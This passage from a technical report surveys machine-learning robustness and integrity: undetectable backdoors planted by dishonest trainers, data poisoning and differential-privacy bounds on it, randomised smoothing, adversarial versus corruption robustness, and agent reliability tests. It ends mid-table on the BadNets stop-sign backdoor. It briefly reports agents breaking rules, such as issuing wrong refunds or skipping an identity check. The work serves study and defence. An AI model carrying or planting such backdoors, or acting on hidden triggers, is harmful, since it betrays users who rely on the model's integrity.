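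Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose honest training always gave a robust classifier. The backdoored copy would have an adversarial example (an input altered to cause an error) next to every input, yet no efficient test could tell it from the honest model. An efficient certifier that never wrongly declares a model robust would therefore have to refuse to certify nearly all honest models too, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoored ones.

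The white-box theorem does not cover today's large models, because their developers train every layer, not just the last. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive further training, but they prove that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. A client who knows which training algorithm to ask for could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them, but this doesn't help a client who is also paying for the trainer's expertise.

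Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) pointed out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that Goldwasser and colleagues had not compared the key holder's adversarial examples with those that anyone else could find. In the cosine network, a person without the key can efficiently find stronger examples than the key holder's, so the backdoor there gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

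Bogdanov and colleagues repaired this for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer gets a key $z$ such that $x$ and $x+z$ produce almost the same output for any $x$. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which two similar inputs get different outputs. It could let two images that should be distinguished pass as a match. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find a comparable pair, and the trainer's advantage grows exponentially with $n/m$. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the weights of honest and tampered networks follow almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help distinguish them. Honest networks contain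 such pairs too, but the malicious trainer knows where to find one in the tampered network.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can only add records to the training data cannot get this kind of secrecy if the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate recogniser. If a trigger rule is too hard for any efficient learner to learn, training on the poisoned data cannot install it either.

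The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model and a representative sample of triggers, which may be hard to get before an attack. It is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Even so, it shows that the cryptographic backdoors require an attacker who controls more than labels, such as a dishonest trainer who can choose the weights or the random numbers.

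### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy limits each record's influence on the trained model, so it also limits what an adversary can achieve by poisoning a few records.

Let $X$ be the clean data set and $X'$ the same data after an adversary has replaced $k$ records. Replace them one at a time, so that $X = X_0, X_1, \dots, X_k = X'$. Under pure differential privacy, each replacement multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes $O$ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and after $k$ of them

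$$P(M(X')\in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(X_{k-1})\in O) \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} P(M(X)\in O).$$

Let $O$ contain every model that its owners would regard as a failure. If clean training produces a failure with probability $\beta$, poisoned training does so with probability at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\beta$. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, prove this for statistical estimates and trace the observation to Dwork and Lei in 2009. The factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ grows quickly:

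| $\varepsilon$ | 1 poisoned record | 10 poisoned records | 100 poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten poisoned records can raise a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 to at most 2.7 in 1,000. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 22, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. These figures count replacing a record as one change. If the guarantee instead covers adding or removing a record, a replacement counts as two changes and the exponent doubles. A nonzero $\delta$ adds a term that also grows with $k$.

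Orchid Pharmacy's owner relabelled 20 adverts. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor for 20 replacements is at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the guarantee gave no protection against that attack. The company would have needed an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.035 to guarantee that 20 replacements could at most double the average failure rate.

A large factor matters less when the failure would otherwise be extremely rare. If a language model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-billion chance of repeating a particular false sentence, ten poisoned records at $\varepsilon = 1$ can raise that chance to at most 22 in a million. A spam filter has only two possible answers and sometimes gives the wrong one even when trained on clean data, so the bound protects it much less.

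### From robust estimators to private ones and back

Statisticians have studied the converse question, whether resistance to poisoning can lead to privacy, more closely than anyone else, but they use "robust" differently from this report. They call an estimator robust if an adversary who corrupts some of the data it learns from cannot change its answer much. This report calls that property integrity against poisoning, and it has nothing to do with inputs altered at the time of use.

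Robustness alone does not make an estimator private. The median of 1,001 salaries barely moves when somebody falsifies ten of them, but publishing it reveals one person's exact salary. Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, give two general reasons for this. Privacy must hold for every possible data set, while robustness makes sense only for data from a reasonably well-behaved source. A private estimator must also be insensitive to ordinary records, as well as to the outliers that a robust estimator has to resist.

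Hopkins and colleagues and Asi and colleagues independently found a general way to build a private estimator out of a robust one. For each possible answer $t$, let $c(t)$ be the number of records that would have to change before the robust estimator gave that answer. The private estimator then picks an answer at random, with

$$P(t) \propto e^{-\varepsilon c(t)/2}.$$

For example, suppose nine people are aged 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60, so their median age is 40. Changing one record could raise the median to 45, for instance by replacing the age 20 with 70. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the weights are as follows.

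| Possible answer | Records that must change | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 90 | 5 | 0.08 |

Replacing one person's record changes each count by at most 1, so it changes each weight by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. Each probability is a weight divided by the sum of the weights, and that sum also changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition of differential privacy requires.

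With nine people, the private answer is too noisy to be useful. With 900 people in the same proportions, about 50 records would have to change before the median reached 45, and the weight of 45 as an answer falls to about one in 70 billion. Robustness therefore helps make the private version accurate, because it will hardly ever choose a distant answer if moving the estimator that far takes many corrupted records.

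Finding $c(t)$ can take impossibly long because it may require searching every way of changing the data. Hopkins and colleagues found versions that run in polynomial time for some important problems, including estimating the mean of a bell-shaped distribution in $d$ dimensions. If the rough location of the mean is known, an error of $\alpha$ requires on the order of $d/\alpha^2 + d/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the number of samples needed even without privacy, and the second is the number that privacy adds. For ten dimensions and an error of 0.1, the first term is 1,000. The second is 100 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 10,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

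Asi and colleagues went further and proved an equivalence for estimating a single bounded number from $n$ records. The smallest error that any private estimator can guarantee equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee when an adversary corrupts a fraction of about

$$\tau \approx \frac{\log n}{n\varepsilon}$$

of the records. With 10,000 records, $\log n$ is 9.2. Privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ is then about as hard as tolerating 9 corrupted records, or 0.09 per cent of the data. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the figure is 92 records, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 921. These are orders of magnitude, since the theorem leaves the constants open.

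The logarithm comes from the limit on poisoning. A private estimator that fails only once in 100 million runs can tolerate a 10,000-fold increase in that probability, to one failure in 10,000 runs. At $\varepsilon = 1$, about nine poisoned records could cause that increase, because $e^{9.2}$ is roughly 10,000.

The theorem does not extend usefully to large models, because in $d$ dimensions the two errors can differ by a factor of about $d$, which is a billion for a neural network with a billion parameters. The conversion can also waste data in simpler problems. Hopkins and colleagues show that, when every coordinate of a mean must be accurate, analysing one particular robust estimator more closely yields a private estimator that can need far fewer samples than the general conversion suggests.

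In March 2026, Chen, Ding and colleagues extended the method to problems where the analyst starts with prior knowledge, in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*. The best estimate of a mean is then the average of the data, pulled somewhat towards the prior guess. A plain average isn't robust, because one absurd record can move it anywhere, and this seems to rule out the method. They therefore designed robust procedures that recover, from corrupted data, the average that the clean data would have had. The resulting private estimators for means and linear regression run in polynomial time, and with enough data their error approaches the best possible without privacy.

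Privacy adds more error when the algorithm must be fast. In the basic case with 100 dimensions, 10,000 records and $\varepsilon = 1$, it adds about 0.01 if computing time is unlimited and about 0.04 for the fast algorithm, again ignoring constants. Chen, Ding and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better, though the evidence relies on a widely used heuristic about which problems are hard.

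### Privacy mathematics for altered inputs

Robustness to altered inputs, the sense used in the rest of this report, has its own connection to differential privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. Differential privacy then limits how much a small change to the image can affect the output.

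Their method, PixelDP, adds random noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, runs the network many times with fresh noise, and averages the scores for each label. Suppose the noise gives pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ for all changes up to a certain size. No such change can reduce the top label's average score $s_1$ by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, or raise the runner-up's score $s_2$ by more than that. The prediction is therefore certain to stay the same if

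$$s_1 > e^{2\varepsilon}\, s_2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $e^{2\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7. If the network gives "stop sign" an average score of 0.75 and "yield sign" 0.20, the certificate holds, because 0.75 exceeds 2.7 × 0.20, or 0.54. With scores of 0.60 and 0.30 it doesn't hold, although that doesn't prove that an attack exists. The scores are estimated from a limited number of runs, so the test has to allow for sampling error. Earlier certified defences had worked only on small networks, but Lecuyer and colleagues certified predictions of Inception, a large image classifier from Google.

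In PixelDP, privacy and robustness share only a proof technique, and the method does not protect anyone's privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that PixelDP is completely different from protecting the training set, and *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) makes the same point. The method doesn't really hide the pixels either, because averaging over many runs cancels the noise.

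Cohen and colleagues sharpened the method in 2019, and it is now known as randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If the top answer comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change to the input smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

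can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and $r$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, taken over all their pixels. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, $r$ is 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has 784 pixels, an attacker could change one pixel by 0.64 or all of them by 0.023 without any effect.

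The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that more noise doesn't always help, because it also destroys information the classifier needs. If doubling $\sigma$ to 1 changed the probabilities to 65 and 35 per cent, the radius would fall to 0.39.

The 2019 certificate was stronger than PixelDP's but seemed unconnected to privacy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu et al., 2024) derives the same radius from a finer version of differential privacy, which records every trade-off between false alarms and missed detections that an observer could achieve. With this derivation, guarantees for successive steps can be combined, even when each step depends on the one before. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this to certify a classifier that removes noise from an image in many small steps.

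Smoothing, which averages a model's answers over nearby inputs, can also defend against the undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it removes all adversarial examples up to a chosen distance, including planted ones, regardless of who trained the model. The bank then doesn't need to find the backdoor, but it must guess how large a change to the input the backdoor requires. A trainer who knows the amount of noise in advance can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. If the bank responds by adding much more noise, the model may become useless on honest applications.

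An adversary may also poison the training data and later alter the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both with a single certificate, which guarantees that the prediction stays the same if the adversary changes at most $R$ training records and moves the input by at most $\rho$. The method adds noise during training and again at prediction, then combines the two privacy guarantees. It worked on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. Here the training noise also limits what one model reveals about its training records. But certification requires knowing how probable different predictions are over random training runs, and each additional run on the same data weakens that protection.

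### Does protecting training data make a model useless?

Villa and colleagues argue that protecting training data fundamentally conflicts with completeness, because a model that must reveal nothing about any of its data cannot learn. They support this with a proof about a classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs.

The proof uses a stricter version of the membership game. The adversary chooses $n-1$ of the $n$ training records and two candidates for the remaining one. The challenger trains the model on the chosen records and one of the candidates, and the adversary inspects the model and guesses which candidate was used. Let $g$ be the amount by which the best adversary's chance of winning exceeds one half.

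Start with $n$ correctly labelled pictures and swap the labels one at a time, until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". Each swap changes one record, so it can change the model's chance of naming a new picture correctly by at most $2g$. At the start that chance is the model's accuracy, $p$. At the end the model has learned the swapped names equally well, so it gives the originally correct name with probability $1-p$. The total change, $2p-1$, is at most $2gn$, and therefore

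$$p \le \tfrac12 + n g.$$

If $g$ is negligible in the cryptographic sense, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$, then $ng$ is also negligible and the classifier does little better than a coin toss. But the bound reaches 1, and so gives no information, once $g$ reaches $1/(2n)$. With 10,000 records, this threshold corresponds to an adversary who wins 50.005 per cent of the time.

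Differential privacy normally allows far more than that. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the adversary may win up to 73 per cent of the time, so $g$ can be 0.23, and the proof shows only that the accuracy is at most 2,311. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is still 250. The proof would restrict a differentially private classifier trained on 10,000 records only if $\varepsilon$ were below about 0.0002.

A simple example shows that a better proof could not close this gap. A public program can sort pictures of cats and dogs into two piles, but can't tell which pile is which. A learner counts how many of its 10,000 labelled pictures support calling the first pile "cat". It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1, typically about one vote in size, and uses that name if the total is above 5,000. This makes the learner differentially private with $\varepsilon = 1$. If all the labels are correct,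 it picks the wrong name with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-5000}$, and the probability would still be negligible if ten labels were false.

The proof also assumes that the learner treats the names as arbitrary symbols, so that it would learn to call dogs "cat" just as easily. Villa and colleagues state this assumption and compare it to a standard simplification in cryptography. The assumption fails for a model that has already learned the word "cat" from public pictures. Such a model could tell cats from dogs without using the private records or revealing anything about them.

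The proof rules out cryptographic secrecy for every record in a learner that relies on those records alone, but it doesn't rule out differential privacy with the values of $\varepsilon$ considered here. The claim that existing methods of protecting training data "fundamentally conflict with completeness" is therefore too strong.

Privacy does conflict with accuracy when a correct answer depends on one person's record. Suppose a hospital's model must state whether Anna has an infection, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and only her record contains the answer. If the model is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 1$ for any change to her record, it can be right at most 73 per cent of the time, because a more accurate model would let an observer guess her record more reliably than differential privacy allows. Adding other patients' records would not raise this limit. For such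 data, Villa and colleagues suggest training a separate model that only authorised users can query.

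## Experiments comparing reliability with robustness to attack

Testers usually measure reliability by drawing inputs at random and counting the mistakes, which rarely turns up rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. The chance that a million random tests hit the failure even once is

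$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.1\%,$$

so these tests can hardly tell this system from one that never fails. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure, a tester would need about three billion tests.

An adversary can search for inputs that cause mistakes instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. Someone with a copy of an image classifier can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker makes a mistake more likely. They then change every pixel slightly in the harmful direction and repeat the calculation, often a hundred times or more. Searching doesn't find every rare failure. The contractor's spam filter lets through any message with a certain string of 20 letters, but someone who can only query the filter can't tell when they have 19 of the letters right.

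Carlini and colleagues also consider attacks useful in ordinary engineering. If a capable adversary tries hard to make a system fail and can't, that is strong evidence that random variation won't make it fail either. Good results under ordinary conditions are much weaker evidence that a system will withstand attack.

### How close the nearest mistake lies

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain with a short calculation how a model can cope well with noise and still have mistakes very close by. Take an image that a model classifies correctly, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to each of its $n$ pixel values. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall, at a distance $d$ from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall matters,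 and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $s$. The model makes a mistake when this number exceeds $d$, so an error rate of $\mu$ puts the wall at

$$d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects the length of the noise, which is typically $s\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the noise has a length of about $388s$. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the length is about $55s$.

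| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest mistake | Noise length ÷ distance, 32 × 32 image | Noise length ÷ distance, 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s | 24 | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 12 | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00s | 9 | 65 |

Random noise is spread over 150,528 directions, while an attacker puts the whole change into the one that leads to the decision boundary. Cutting the error rate under noise ten-million-fold, from one in a hundred to one in a billion, moves the boundary only 2.6 times as far away. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation $s$ of 0.1, the boundary is then 0.6 away from the image. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, that distance is a change of about two-fifths of one brightness level per value on the usual 0–255 scale, which nobody would see.

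Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but a theorem about Gaussian distributions limits how much another shape could improve robustness. If the error rate in noise is $\mu$ and below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a mistake, whatever the boundary's shape. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance. The theorem measures distances from noisy images, but an attacker normally starts from a clean one, so Ford and colleagues had to check by experiment whether a flat boundary is a good approximation for clean images.

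### Noise, attacks and fog

The experiments used two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. For each test image, the researchers estimated the noise level that causes errors 1 per cent of the time, then searched for the nearest mistake. For most images, the distance to that mistake was close to the flat-wall prediction. One network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle mistake at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189, while the noise had a length of about 31. A search that accepted any wrong label found a mistake at only 0.024. The measured distances are upper limits, because a better search might find closer mistakes.

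Ford and colleagues then tested whether training against noise helps against attacks, and vice versa. They compared an ordinary network with one trained on noisy images and one given adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers attack the model as it trains and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images, and noise training moderately improved robustness to attack, though less than adversarial training did. The researchers also tested all three networks on a benchmark of images with simulated noise, blur, bad weather and digital distortion. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity except in the last row.

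| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Both methods raised the average but made the network perform much worse in fog and at altered contrast. A developer who tested only noise and attacks would have missed this drop, and fog may matter more than either for a roadside camera.

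The benchmark also showed that a network can be brittle with no attacker involved. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57 per cent of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was only 10 per cent on the same kind of images loaded from the benchmark's compressed files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits behaved differently from the photograph networks. It resisted small attacks, but its accuracy was only 78.2 per cent under Gaussian noise and 27.5 per cent under speckled "pepper" noise, compared with 96.9 and 81.4 per cent for an ordinary network. The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding erases small changes, so it protects against an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly, but not against noise that changes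 some pixels a lot.

### One problem or two?

Ford and colleagues conclude that researchers who study attacks and those who study corruption "seem to be attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways". Their case is strongest for Gaussian noise in photographs, where a measurable error rate under noise implies that there is a misclassified image nearby. Developers can use this link to reject bad defences with a simple noise test. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken gave no improvement in Gaussian noise, so the test would have raised doubts about them from the start.

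A good result in noise proves much less about robustness to attack. Ford and colleagues calculated that even with very heavy noise ($s = 0.6$), the error rate would have to fall below $10^{-15}$ before the nearest misclassified image was more than 5 away. Changes smaller than 5 are almost invisible in ImageNet pictures. Nobody can run enough random tests to confirm an error rate that low.

Other experiments have found less transfer. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, cite earlier work showing that robustness to attack and robustness to corruption carry over to each other only to a limited extent. Their own results show that robustness to one kind of corruption may not even carry over to another. They trained networks on images with random noise of various shapes and tested them on 19 corruptions,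 four of which were types of noise. In one network, training with strong noise cut the average error across all 19 from 51.3 to 46.3 per cent. But the error rose slightly on the 15 corruptions that were not noise, from 46.2 to 46.4 per cent, and it rose on clean images from 23.2 to 29.0 per cent. Mixing several shapes of noise worked much better, with errors of 39.3 per cent across all 19 corruptions and 41.8 per cent on those 15.

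*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrowed an internal layer of a network to as little as a fifth of its greatest relative width to vary the network's capacity. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2 to 50.2 per cent, and accuracy on clean images also fell. Robustness to attack was low at every width. A network can therefore gain 27 points of accuracy on corrupted images and remain about as easy to attack. This doesn't establish that accuracy on corrupted images and robustness to attack are independent, because robustness to attack was too low even at the greatest width to fall much further.

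Reliability also includes coping with a change in the mix of inputs. For example, a model that learned to recognise cows mostly from pictures with grass should still recognise a cow on a beach. Earlier researchers found that adversarial training can make a model worse at this. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion, but identifies exceptions when the attacks used in training are small.

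Reliability and robustness to attack are therefore related but distinct problems. Mistakes on noisy inputs do reveal weakness to attack, but the fog results show that making a model more robust to attack can make it less reliable in conditions that customers will meet. The digit network shows that this can happen even with noise.

### Accuracy under attack on standard benchmarks

Without special training, high accuracy on ordinary inputs gives a model almost no protection against attack. Carlini and colleagues report that even where models outperform people on ordinary inputs, small adversarial changes can often reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing or below.

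RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models trained to resist attack. On its main CIFAR-10 list, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3 per cent. The models ranked 33rd to 36th on that list classify 88 to 90 per cent of images correctly without an attack and about 60 per cent under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) used ten models from the March 2026 leaderboard. One of them classified 88.7 per cent of clean images and 66.1 per cent of attacked ones correctly. Another was more accurate on clean images, at 93.7 per cent, but less accurate under attack, at 63.9 per cent.

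Even these figures hold only for the stated perturbation set. When *Auto-ART* let the attacker choose among several kinds of change, the worst-case result averaged 23.5 percentage points lower across the ten models. This resembles the result for corruptions, where training for noise did little to improve performance on fog.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

RobustBench tests every model with the same four attacks, known together as AutoAttack. This fixed test makes it possible to compare many models. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, took 98 models from the CIFAR-10 list alone. But the score is only an upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack, because an attack designed for that model might reduce its accuracy further.

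A fixed test is less of a problem for reliability. Fog doesn't change when a manufacturer improves its cameras, so a good collection of foggy pictures remains a fair test of the new model. Because attackers adapt their tactics to the defence, Carlini and colleagues consider tests with attacks that take no account of it to be "of very limited utility", even if those attacks were the best available against earlier defences.

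Adaptive testing, in which researchers tailor the attack to the defence, has repeatedly broken defences that looked strong against fixed attacks. Many of these defences had only disrupted the calculation that guides the attacker's search, and an adapted search could still find the harmful inputs. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, of the hundreds of papers on such defences since 2014, they knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. The leaderboard therefore restricts which models it admits, to keep out those that only obstruct the search. Automated checks can also help detect this flaw. The one in *Auto-ART* flagged 11 of 12 setups known to have it, though with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 64 per cent.

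A few hundred or a few thousand random inputs are enough to give a good estimate of average accuracy, with a margin of error, but no such sample can estimate accuracy under the worst-case attack. If one attack fails, another may still succeed, so confidence in a defence has to come from many hard and inventive attempts that failed to break it, or from a mathematical certificate of the kind randomised smoothing provides.

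### Why spare copies help less against an attacker

Engineers often improve reliability by adding redundancy. Suppose three classifiers each make a mistake on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of one another, and the system goes with the majority. The system fails only when at least two are wrong, with probability

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

The improvement depends on the models' errors being independent. Suppose each model has a 5 per cent error rate, but 4 per cent of inputs are so hard that all three models get them wrong. Even if the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 4 per cent of the time. In their September 2026 review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie report recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. They advise against multiplying the reliabilities of such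 components unless there is evidence that their failures are independent.

Attackers deliberately make failures happen together. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, pointed out that physically separate computers tend to break down independently, but an attack that works against one copy will probably work against the others. Adding copies alone therefore helps a system survive faults but not attacks. It can also harm confidentiality, since each copy is another place to steal the data or the keys from.

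As a simplified example, suppose three classifiers decide by majority vote. An attacker can always fool the first, and the altered input also fools each of the other two with probability $q$, independently. The attacker needs only one more vote, so the attack succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^2$.

| Chance that the attack transfers to another model | Chance that it fools the majority |
|---|---|
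| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 99% |

In the first row, the altered input fools the other models no more often than an ordinary input would, but the system fails 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.7 per cent because the attacker already controls one vote. Three copies of the same model have a transfer rate of 100 per cent. Models with different designs and training data should have a lower rate, which fits Schneider's advice to reduce the chance that one attack works on several components. But an attacker who has copies of all three models can treat the vote as a single model and search directly for an input that fools two of them.

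### Reliability of AI agents

A single error rate is not enough to evaluate agents, because they take many steps and can do damage on the way to a correct result. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-bench, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

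Each agent attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made a fifth of the tool calls run into a fault such as a timeout. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules. From these runs they calculated twelve measures:

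| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness (to ordinary variation) | Tool faults; changed formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; telling successes from failures; a combined score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules; how serious the violations are |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in customer service, where the set of actions is limited, than in open-ended web research.

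All the models had trouble repeating their results. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt under the same conditions. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA the cost of a task varied widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task. With only five runs per task, the outcome consistency scores overstate how consistent the most erratic agents are, by up to 0.2 on average.

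Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were only reworded. The effect of rewording was stronger on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different search.

Newer models, especially Anthropic's, were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, their confidence was hardly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and some recent models were worse at this. An agent that gives 70 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

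These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single software framework, and the safety scores depend on another language model's judgement. Switching off randomness may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

The tests excluded adversarial attacks, so they can't show whether the more reliable agents are also harder to attack. Consistency could even help an attacker, since a trick that works once on a consistent agent will probably work again. Some of the safety checks are close to security tests. One rule for τ-bench is that the agent must not give in to emotional appeals or accept false claims of authority. Rabanser and colleagues also describe a hypothetical agent that skips an identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so the booking is correct and no harm follows, but someone who guessed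 a booking reference could get in the same way. A test that records broken rules as well as wrong results would catch this weakness.

### Attacks as stress tests

Pan and colleagues define reliability more broadly. In their view, a claim that an AI system is reliable is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence. They count expected adversarial conditions among the operating conditions, and privacy breaches and unauthorised actions among the failures, so robustness to attack is part of reliability. This definition is useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a system, but if reliability is reported as a single figure, good results in ordinary use could mask a weakness to attack.

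Reliability engineers have estimated failure rates in the field for self-driving cars. From December 2017 to November 2019, four companies testing in California recorded 479 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode. Cruise had 0.120 disengagements per thousand miles, and its rate fell by about 7 per cent a month. Waymo had a lower rate, 0.083, but its apparent improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A rate per mile makes sense for failures caused by traffic, weather and faults that the cars meet as they drive, but much less sense for attacks, because their number can rise from none to hundreds in the week that somebody publishes a method.

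Pan and colleagues also recommend using attacks for accelerated testing. In such testing, engineers run a component hotter or harder than normal so that failures appear in weeks instead of years, then calculate what the results imply for normal use. In one study they describe, researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier at several strengths, counted its mistakes, and tracked how its accuracy fell and recovered as they retrained it.

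For a learned model, the difficult step is calculating the error rate in normal use from the results of an attack. Ford and colleagues' formula does this when the boundary is nearly flat. If the nearest mistake an attack can find is at a distance of 0.6, the formula implies that noise with $s = 0.1$ causes about one error in a billion, so a million random tests would almost certainly find none. The same calculation would have been badly wrong for the digit network, whose boundary is far from flat. Small attacks on it mostly failed, yet Gaussian noise with $s = 0.3$ made it misread more than a fifth of the digits.

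## Experiments on integrity: poisoned data, backdoors and injected instructions

The invented spam filter kept its test score after Orchid Pharmacy's owner poisoned the training data, because none of the test messages came from Orchid. In experiments, real image classifiers and language models have likewise kept their usual accuracy while an attacker controlled what they did in the cases the attacker cared about.

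### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it only if it scores well on images the firm has never seen. Acting as a dishonest firm, they trained networks to find traffic signs in American road photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, but to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever it carried a small sticker.

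| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | – |
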